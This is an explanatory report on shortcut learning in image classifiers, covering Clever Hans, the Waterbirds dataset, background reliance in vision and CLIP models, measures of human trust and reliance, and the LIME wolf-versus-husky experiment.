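# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and its effect on human trust

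## Shortcuts, trust and joint performance: the basic terms

Image classifiers are programs that assign a label to a picture. A classifier may label wolves correctly in thousands of photographs because of the snow in them. This fault is usually called shortcut learning, but machine-learning researchers also name it after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin. In 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read and recognise musical notes, answering by tapping a hoof. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) reports the experiments that ended the belief in his abilities, at least among psychologists. They showed that the horse was watching the questioner and stopped tapping when that person's head moved. Shortcut learning becomes a problem for people when a doctor or an inspector has to decide whether to accept a classifier's answer, because the answer alone does not show what it is based on.

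### The horse and the head movement

Many people suspected that Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, was using a trick. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to horses, reported that it had found no trick. A zoologist named Schillings came as a sceptic but was convinced when Hans gave him correct answers in von Osten's absence.

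Pfungst first showed Hans cards with numbers that no person present could see. In 49 such trials the horse tapped the right number 8% of the time, against 98% in 42 trials in which the questioner knew the card. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% (two answers) of the 35 in which he did not. He was responding to tiny, unintentional movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they raised their heads with a slight jerk, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

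Hans followed a rule, roughly "tap until the questioner's head goes up". At an ordinary exhibition, this rule gave the right answer because the questioner could do the sum, so more exhibitions would not have shown spectators whether Hans was calculating or responding to the movement. To find out, Pfungst had to separate the movement from the correct answer, which he did cleanly by asking for 7 while signalling 14.

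### What makes a rule a shortcut

An image classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. Training gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers then measure its accuracy on photographs held back from training. This procedure doesn't specify what makes a bird a waterbird, as Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, so the classifier can use any feature that predicts the label.

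*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on systematically different data. Most later work starts from this definition. "The same distribution" means that the same process produced and sampled both sets of images, which developers usually achieve by splitting one collection at random.

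In their toy example, a small neural network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with this arrangement, but its accuracy drops to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned where the shapes are and not what they look like. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules also work on new pictures of the same kind, so testing on more of them can't distinguish between the rules.

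A shortcut differs from overfitting because it passes the ordinary test on held-back images. An overfitted rule fails that test because it works on the training images but not on new images of the same sort. Shortcut errors also differ from ordinary errors. Any rule, including the one the developers wanted, will sometimes fail on a blurred photograph or a bird half hidden by reeds, but errors from a shortcut occur mostly where the accidental link is broken. Nobody notices the shortcut because the classifier also uses it to reach correct answers.

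The bird's shape is a core feature, a property that makes the label correct. The water behind the bird is a spurious feature, which accompanies the label in the training photographs without making it correct. A duck on a lawn is a conflicting image, one in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Steinmann and colleagues trace spurious features to two sources. Some links exist in the world, since waterbirds spend their time near water. Others come from how the data were collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.

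Which features count as core depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water would be core and the bird spurious. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer, though people usually have firm expectations about it, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition in the field. Steinmann and colleagues reject an earlier proposal that reserved "spurious" for features that do not predict the label. They argue that a feature can accompany the label in every image and still be spurious. In that case the data contain no conflicting images, so accuracy on those data cannot reveal the problem.

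Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, measured how large the hidden loss of accuracy can be. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits marked with a small square that gave away the label, then tested them on digits where the square didn't help. Accuracy fell from 99.9% on the training images to 78.9% on the test images. The same kind of model, trained without squares, reached 98.8% on its test. On pictures of clothing, accuracy fell further, from 99.5% to 58.3%, but the model trained without squares also dropped, from 98.7% to 89.1%. So roughly ten of the 41 points lost on clothing seem to come from overfitting, and the square accounts for most of the rest.

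Friedrich and colleagues could see the loss because they had planted the square and knew to remove it. Developers who use images from the web or a hospital archive usually don't know of any such feature to remove. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images. When they do, accuracy stays high during both model selection and evaluation.

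### Saliency maps

Researchers can look for shortcuts they don't already know about by checking which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction. A saliency map, or heatmap, marks the regions estimated to have influenced it. If the map for a "waterbird" prediction highlights the pond, the model may be using the background as a shortcut. This report uses "model attention" to mean the regions that a saliency map marks, not the attention weights inside a transformer, a common type of neural network. "Attention divergence" is the mismatch between model attention and the regions that people look at or name as relevant.

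The map is an estimate computed by a separate method, and different methods can give different results. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly their models focused on the wrong region, and for the digit models three common methods gave 23.1%, 38.7% and 59.8%. All three detected some reliance on the square, but a person who saw only one of the maps could get a quite different idea of how serious it was, depending on which map they saw.

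### Trust and reliance

People may not change their beliefs when they see evidence about a rule. When the first blinder tests failed, von Osten became furious with the horse. His visitors thought he would change his mind, but the next day he believed in Hans as firmly as before. Spectators who had learned from Schillings which movements to look for came back and said they could see none.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence, follows the psychological tradition in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour based on the system's advice. Trust is thus a person's belief that the model will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants rated six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI"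 and "I can depend on the AI." Other studies use longer questionnaires. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with a model's advice, five of which used a Trust in Automation questionnaire.

Such questionnaires mostly come from research on older kinds of automation, and they do not always measure what they were designed to measure. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, 2024) tested the most widely used one (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) on 1,485 participants. It was designed to give a single score, but the answers fitted two dimensions, trust and distrust, better than one. A person can therefore have some of each, which cannot be seen from a single score.

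Reliance is what people do with the model's advice. The agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the model's, is easy to compute but can be misleading, because a person who ignores the model still agrees with it whenever both reach the same answer. The switching rate avoids this problem but requires a two-step design, in which people answer, see the advice, and may then revise; 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. In the stricter version, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes, the switching rate is the share of answers initially different from the model's that people change to match it. Both rates can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so they can't show whether following the model was a good idea.

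Trust and reliance are loosely related. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's decisions by the trust they had last reported. Higher trust went with more acceptance of wrong advice (correlations of 0.500 to 0.780), and lower trust with more rejection of right advice (−0.903 to −0.742). These correlations are between group averages, which hide most of the variation, so they are weak evidence about any one person. Other studies found differences between trust and reliance. In *Why not both?* (2023), reliance was 33.11% higher but trust only 5.51% higher in the decisions where participants switched to the model's answer, though the paper treats this comparison as only qualitative. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because social barriers kept them from the experts.

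### Joint performance

Joint performance is the accuracy of the decisions a person makes with the model's help. It can fall while trust and reliance both rise.

A volunteer sorts 100 photographs of moths into two species. Alone she would get 80 right, and a classifier gets 75 right. Both are right on 60 photographs and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 35, where she is right on 20 and the classifier on 15. She answers first, then sees the classifier's label, and switches ten times, eight of them to a correct answer. She therefore keeps 18 of her 20 correct answers and gains 8, for a final score of 60 + 18 + 8 = 86. A second, equally skilled volunteer gets the same labels with a heatmap that highlights the moth's wings every time, whether the label is right or wrong. She is impressed and switches 28 times, 12 of them to a correct answer. She keeps only 4 of her 20 correct answers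 and gains 12, for a final score of 60 + 4 + 12 = 76.

| Invented example | Label only | Label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Agreement rate | 75 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Switching rate | 10 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the classifier was right | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Right first answers kept when the classifier was wrong | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
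| Correct final answers | 86 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns, but the second volunteer trusts it more, follows it more, and gets four more photographs wrong than she would have alone. A heatmap could plausibly raise trust without justifying it. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which even randomly generated heatmaps raised people's trust.

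The second volunteer lacks appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers count these in different ways. Ten of their 22 studies use the older count, in which every final answer that matches wrong advice is over-reliance. By that count, the first volunteer over-relied on 7 of the classifier's 25 mistakes, or 28%. But on five of those photographs, she had already chosen the wrong species before seeing any advice. Another ten studies follow a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues and count only the cases where the advice could have made a difference, which are the corrected and kept first answers in the table. By that count, she over-relied on the classifier for 2 photographs out of 20, or 10%. The same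 behaviour produces both figures, so it is unwise to compare over-reliance across studies without checking which count they use.

With perfect appropriate reliance, either volunteer would have given 95 correct answers, missing only the five photographs on which person and classifier made the same mistake. *Assessing healthy distrust* objects that this is only a theoretical aim, because someone who could always tell when the model is wrong would hardly need it. That seems right, so 95 serves as an upper limit for comparison rather than a target.

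A more modest standard is complementarity, which means that the person and the model perform better together than either does alone. The first volunteer meets it, scoring 86 with the classifier's advice, while she scores 80 alone and the classifier scores 75. This is a stricter test than whether the model helped. If the classifier had scored 95 alone and the volunteer 88 with its advice, the advice would have improved her score, but leaving the whole job to the classifier would have been better still. Complementarity also requires the person and the model to make different mistakes, because neither can correct the other on photographs where both go wrong in the same way.

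Shortcuts can cause errors that people are able to correct. A classifier that relies on water to identify ducks fails on a duck on a lawn, which a person who knows ducks recognizes easily. But all these measures depend only on the answers, not on the reasons for them. If every photograph in an experiment shows the expected background, the classifier with the shortcut is nearly always right. A participant who follows it blindly then gets an almost perfect score for appropriate reliance, while one who overrules it because the heatmap highlights the pond loses points. If enough photographs show a conflicting background, the second participant scores higher. The choice of test photographs therefore determines much of the result.

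## Waterbirds: how a classifier comes to rely on the background

Waterbirds is a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classifiers that are accurate on average but fail on rare kinds of image. Because they made the pictures themselves, they could choose how often the background conflicted with the bird and measure how badly a classifier did on the pictures where it did.

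### Building the pictures

Sagawa and colleagues started from a collection of bird photographs that records each bird's species and exact outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. In the training pictures, about 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and about 95% of the landbirds have forest. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

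| Group | Training pictures | Share | Label given by a background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

The four groups add up to 4,795 images, the total that Sagawa and colleagues give. Labeling every image with a water background "waterbird" and every other image "landbird" would be correct for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of them, or 95.0%. The 240 errors would all be conflicting images.

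The test set contains 5,794 pictures, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Sagawa and colleagues put half of its landbirds on water backgrounds and half of its waterbirds on land backgrounds. A classifier that always predicts the bird type from the background is therefore right on 50% of the test pictures, with 100% accuracy in both groups where the background matches the bird and 0% in both groups where it conflicts.

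### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups, and the background rule scores 0% on this measure.

Sagawa and colleagues report this figure alongside an average that weights each group by its share of the training pictures. This average estimates how accurate the classifier would be on new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set. The background rule scores 95.0% on this average, although it labels only half of the actual test pictures correctly.

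They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, starting from weights that earlier training on other photographs had produced. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, gave these results on the test set:

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background rule (calculated) | 95.0% | 0% |
| One pass through the training pictures | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Long training with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
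| 300 passes, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Best settings found in a search | 97.0% | 63.7% |

After one pass, the network nearly follows the background rule. A network that labeled every bird a landbird would also score 0% in its worst group, but its average would be only 76.8%, so labeling everything a landbird can't explain the result. After 300 passes, the network does much better on the conflicting images, though it still mislabels 40% of its worst group. These mistakes barely affect the average, which would fall by only 1.2 points if the network got every waterbird on land wrong.

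Birds that are hard to recognise can also lower a worst-group score, but they are not the main cause here, because a training method that targets the worst group raised its accuracy to 91.4% on the same pictures. A more serious limit in practice is that somebody must already suspect the background and label it in every test picture.

### Why training settles on the background

The bird predicts the label correctly in every training picture, while the background does so in only 95% of them. The classifier still learns to use the background first because of how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reduces the average loss.

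The loss on one picture is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when the classifier gives both labels equal probability (*p* = 0.5) and close to zero when *p* is close to 1. Gradient descent averages the loss over the training pictures and repeatedly changes the network's weights a little in the direction that lowers this average fastest. Pictures that the classifier gets badly wrong affect the weights most, while those it already labels correctly with high probability have little effect.

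This example uses an invented classifier with only two weights. One weight multiplies a background signal, which is +3 for water and −3 for land. The other multiplies a bird signal, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background signal is three times as strong because the background fills more of the picture. The classifier adds the two products and labels the picture "waterbird" if the sum is positive. Both weights start at zero, so *p* = 0.5 for every picture.

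The first step raises the background weight in proportion to ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35, since 95% of the pictures increase it and 5% decrease it. The bird weight rises in proportion to ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its signal gives 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 for the background and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the bird. The background's contribution is larger, so after one step the classifier labels every picture by its background. A duck on land, for example, scores 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, and the classifier calls it a landbird because the score is negative.

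As the classifier learns to label the matching pictures correctly, they have less effect on its weights. A classifier that uses only the background reaches its lowest average loss when it gives 95% probability to the label that the background suggests. The average loss is then 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.20, which is 71% below the starting loss of 0.69. At this point, the few conflicting pictures, each with a large error, lower the background weight exactly as much as the many matching pictures raise it.

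Any further improvement has to come from something other than the background. The two-weight classifier can only use the bird, so its bird weight keeps growing until it also classifies the conflicting pictures correctly. A large network can instead memorise each of the 240 conflicting pictures from details such as a particular branch or the angle of a wing. The training loss is then near zero, so further training does little to improve how the network recognises birds. The 300-pass network seems to have done much of this, because it labelled every training picture correctly in all four groups but only 60.0% of new pictures from its worst group.

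Still, 60.0% is far above the 0% of the background rule, so the network had learned something about birds. One family of correction methods retrains only the last layer, on the assumption that the earlier layers already represent the core features well enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that such retraining can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

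### Predictivity and availability

The two-weight example assumes that the background signal is stronger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this assumption in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. The network relies on a highly available feature more than its predictivity justifies.

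They first used artificial data in which they could set both properties. Each of the 3,200 training examples was a list of 100 numbers that contained two hidden features. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was no more predictive than the core feature, but they amplified it so that it changed the numbers more. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut feature, but only as much as is justified by how well it predicts the label.

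When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs as the invented classifier does, showed little of it. Networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units were already biased.

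The same thing happened with simple pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave information about the label. Hermann and colleagues varied availability by changing the size of the shapes. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on a large circle even when the small square predicted the label better.

They also derived a formula for the trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. Under their approximations, the network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*. Here *a* is the feature's amplification, and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity, which is 1.64 for a feature that is right 95% of the time and 2.33 for one that is right 99% of the time. A 95% background would therefore outweigh a 99% bird if it were more than about 1.4 times as available (2.33 ÷ 1.64). The derivation shows that a modest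 advantage in availability can be enough to make a network rely more on the less predictive feature. However, it assumes features that vary little within each class and replaces part of the network's mathematics with a simpler curve, so the 1.4 shouldn't be taken as a prediction for ResNet-50.

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where the bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted, much more steeply than for the optimal classifier. They concluded that the background is more available than the bird. By itself, this is an argument by elimination, because "availability" here means whatever predictivity does not explain.

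Their next experiment is better evidence because they changed the pictures. They enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background, or removed its colour. Each change made the background less available in a way they had specified beforehand, and each raised accuracy on the conflicting pictures. They found the same pattern in networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. So the background becomes a shortcut in Waterbirds partly because it is large and colourful, in addition to matching the label 95% of the time.

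### Natural photographs

The Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but the best-known natural example of reliance on the background is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial recognition service gave them. For cows on a pasture, the service's first label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For the two photographs taken by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels, which included "water" and "beach". These photographs illustrate the problem, but three are too few to measure how common it is.

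The measurements in the same paper come from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in pictures taken at the same places on other days, and 41.04% in pictures from nine new places. Each place has its own mix of species, so the scenery behind an animal helps predict which species it is.

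Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% at the old places and 19.56% at the new ones. Cropping removes most of the background but also enlarges the animal, so the background may not explain all of the improvement. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new places, so other differences, such as the lighting or the camera angle, probably matter too.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background more cleanly. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, some from the same class and others from a class chosen at random.

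A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of those with a new background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points even when the new background matched the class, probably in large part because of rough edges and other effects of the pasting. Xiao and colleagues count only the 6.0-point gap between the two kinds of new background as reliance on the background's class. This gap was 6 to 14 points for the various networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

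They also reported larger figures that measure other things:

- Networks trained on backgrounds with the objects removed still chose the right class in about 40 to 50% of pictures, against 11% for guessing. This shows how much information the backgrounds contain.
- For 87.5% of the objects, there was at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds for each object.
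- A network trained on the original nine-class photographs needed the background to get about 35% of them right.

Xiao and colleagues do not consider all reliance on the background a fault, because people also use context, and the background may be necessary when the object is blurred.

### Architecture and scale

Background reliance might be a weakness of particular networks that a different design or more training data would fix. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared three designs on images with planted shortcuts. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, scan a picture with small filters. Multi-layer perceptrons connect every pixel to every unit in the next layer. Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and learn which patches to combine. The researchers planted either a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, whose position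 depended on the class, or a change of brightness in one region. They then tested each network once with the shortcuts and once without them.

With the white squares, all three designs were nearly perfect on the first test and much worse on the second. Performance dropped the least for convolutional networks and the most for vision transformers, and faster training (a higher learning rate) made the drops larger. But the source is a two-page student abstract that contradicts itself on one point. According to its summary, transformers without positional encodings (signals that mark where each patch lies) are especially prone to shortcuts, but according to its results section, transformers *with* them did worst. The results section is more plausible because the shortcut here is a position. For the same reason, the ranking may not apply to backgrounds.

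Larger models make fewer mistakes but still rely on the background. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but lost less accuracy when the background changed. Much of the later evidence concerns CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a landbird" and picks the closest. *SAGE* (2025) explains how a shortcut can arise without any class labels. Captions often leave out the background, so if most pictures captioned as landbirds show land, the model links land with the word "landbird" and matches a duck on a lawn to the wrong description.

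Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 models of this type. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 pictures. One mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these pictures than on the original photographs. The drop was almost zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

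An accuracy drop alone doesn't show that the background caused the mistakes, a point Agarwal and colleagues make in criticizing an earlier benchmark. They therefore made a saliency map for every prediction and counted a mistake as background-driven if the map mostly marked the background. For the same CLIP model, 15.6% of the mistakes were background-driven, or 7.5% of all pictures. Even if none of these mistakes had occurred with the original photographs, they would explain less than a third of the 23.78-point drop. More often, the model confused similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, while the map marked the animal.

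Three of the models differ in size but were trained on the same images and captions, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of the effect of size. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors caused by the background.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
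|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-H | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

The largest model is slightly more accurate than the smallest but makes background-driven errors just as often. These rows support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that scaling alone cannot remove the problem. They also argue that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on the background, but their figures for this are less convincing. Among the models that use the coarsest patches, one trained on such data had a background-driven share of 23.6%, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's original CLIP.

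Shrinking the objects roughly doubled the background-driven share in most models. This is expected from Hermann and colleagues' results on size, but a smaller object also leaves more background for the saliency map to mark. All these shares are accurate only if the maps correctly show what influenced the model.

Researchers still use Waterbirds to test corrections for CLIP. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures one correction's worst-group accuracy over the same four groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports another that keeps worst-group accuracy above 90% even when the training set contains no conflicting images. Multimodal models give written answers to questions about pictures, and Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds no longer challenges these models when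 they have had no special training on it.

One study looked for shortcuts in ordinary photographs. For each object, a language model suggested cues, meaning things that often appear beside it, and an object detector sorted the photographs by whether they contained those cues. Multimodal models were then asked whether the object was present. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognised objects in 88.0% of the photographs with the cue and 67.6% of those without it. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It was also seven times as likely to report a nonexistent hydrant in a street scene as elsewhere. Telling the models which cues could mislead them made little difference.

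These gaps probably overestimate typical reliance somewhat, because Hosseini and colleagues tested up to 32 possible cues for each object and kept the one with the largest gap, and because a hydrant in a warehouse may also be harder to see for other reasons. They did check the gaps against a random baseline, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. They tested small models, including the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 from 2026, so their results show that the problem persists in multimodal models, but not whether the largest current models still have it.

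Multimodal models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), every model tested on Waterbirds wrote in a significant share of its answers that it was relying on the bird's surroundings. On celebrity photographs, where hair colour is correlated with gender, no model wrote that it used gender to decide whether someone was blond, although many mentioned the person's gender in their reasoning.

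## Wolves and huskies: trust before and after an explanation

The Waterbirds experiments measured how classifiers use the background, but not how people react when they learn this. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. They asked 27 people whether they trusted the classifier, then showed them which parts of each photograph had influenced its predictions and asked again. Ten people trusted it before seeing these explanations, and three did afterwards.

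### The experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Google's Inception, an existing image network, turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier (logistic regression) learned to separate the two animals from these numbers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

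Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made the classifier bad on purpose, which people often leave out when they retell the story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay about a similar tale involving army tanks, quotes a 2017 article in which the network simply turned out to have learned to detect snow. A news item from the University of California, Irvine, describes a talk in which Singh presented the classifier as a student's work that seemed accurate at first. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment isn't evidence that such shortcuts arise by accident. The camera-trap results of Beery and colleagues are much better evidence for that.

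The 27 subjects were graduate students and professors in machine learning and related fields. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people who already knew about spurious correlations. Each subject saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The two mistakes were conflicting images: a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, labelled "wolf". The subjects then answered three questions:

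1. Do you trust this algorithm to work well in the real world?
2. Why?
3. How do you think it tells the wolves from the huskies?

The subjects then saw the same ten photographs with an explanation for each prediction and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the responses and decided by majority whether each subject had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

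| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

Nearly half the subjects suspected the background before they saw any explanation. The two conflicting images among the ten photographs were a strong hint to anyone who knew what to look for.

### How LIME works

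The explanations came from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It explains one prediction at a time and needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs, so it works with any classifier. For a photograph, it proceeds as follows:

1. Split the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random subset of the patches hidden.
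3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the standard LIME software makes 1,000 copies of an image, hides each patch with a probability of one half, and usually displays the top five patches.

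Formally, the explanation of a picture *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *f* is the classifier and *z* is one of the altered copies. The list *z*′ has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden one, and π(*z*) is larger the closer the copy is to *x*. L therefore measures how badly the simple model imitates the classifier on pictures similar to *x*. The term Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if *g* uses at most *K* patches and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to *K* patches.

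In a small invented example, a photograph of a husky is divided into three patches: the snow, the dog and some trees. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90. With three patches there are only eight possible copies, so LIME can try them all.

| Snow | Dog | Trees | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.90 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.86 |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.92 |
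| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.88 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.12 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.08 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.22 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.18 |

If all copies count equally, a formula from Garreau and Mardaoui gives the weight of a patch as the average output with the patch visible minus the average output with it hidden. For the snow this is 0.89 − 0.15 = 0.74, for the dog 0.49 − 0.55 = −0.06, and for the trees 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04. With the software's usual weighting by closeness to the original, a copy with one hidden patch counts 0.76 times as much as the original, a copy with two hidden patches counts 0.24 times as much, and the copy with everything hidden hardly counts. Fitting the linear model this way changes the patch weights only slightly, to 0.76 for the snow, −0.04 for the dog and 0.04 for the trees. An explanation limited to one patch would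 therefore show only the snow.

The method cannot explain a rule that doesn't depend on a particular part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". The method's linear model may also fit badly when the effect of one patch depends strongly on another.

A patch's weight also depends on how the software hides it. By default, the software fills each patch with that patch's average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula suggests that a patch that barely changes when filled this way can get a weight near zero even if the classifier depends on it. A patch of smooth white snow would barely change. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed the patches out, which avoids this problem.

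The user also has to decide how many patches to display, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) notes that LIME offers no rule for choosing. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) count more than 21,000 papers that cite the original LIME paper. They list instability among the method's known faults, since two runs on the same picture can give different explanations. Instability was less of a concern in the husky experiment because the experimenters already knew what the classifier was using and could tell whether an explanation was right.

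### How much the drop in trust shows

The drop in trust is probably real, but with only 27 subjects it is less certain than the result about snow. The published counts don't show how each person changed, but at least 13 people must have started to name the snowy background, and at most two stopped. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur less than 0.3% of the time. For trust, the corresponding chance is 1.6% if seven people lost trust and nobody gained it. It is 9.2% in the least favourable case, in which all ten who trusted the classifier lost their trust and three others gained it.

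It is less clear that the explanations caused the drop. Everyone looked at the same photographs twice, and some might have noticed the snow just by looking again. Being asked the same question again, right after seeing something new, also suggests that a different answer is expected. A second group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from these effects. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that the experiment also lacked a group with uninformative explanations.

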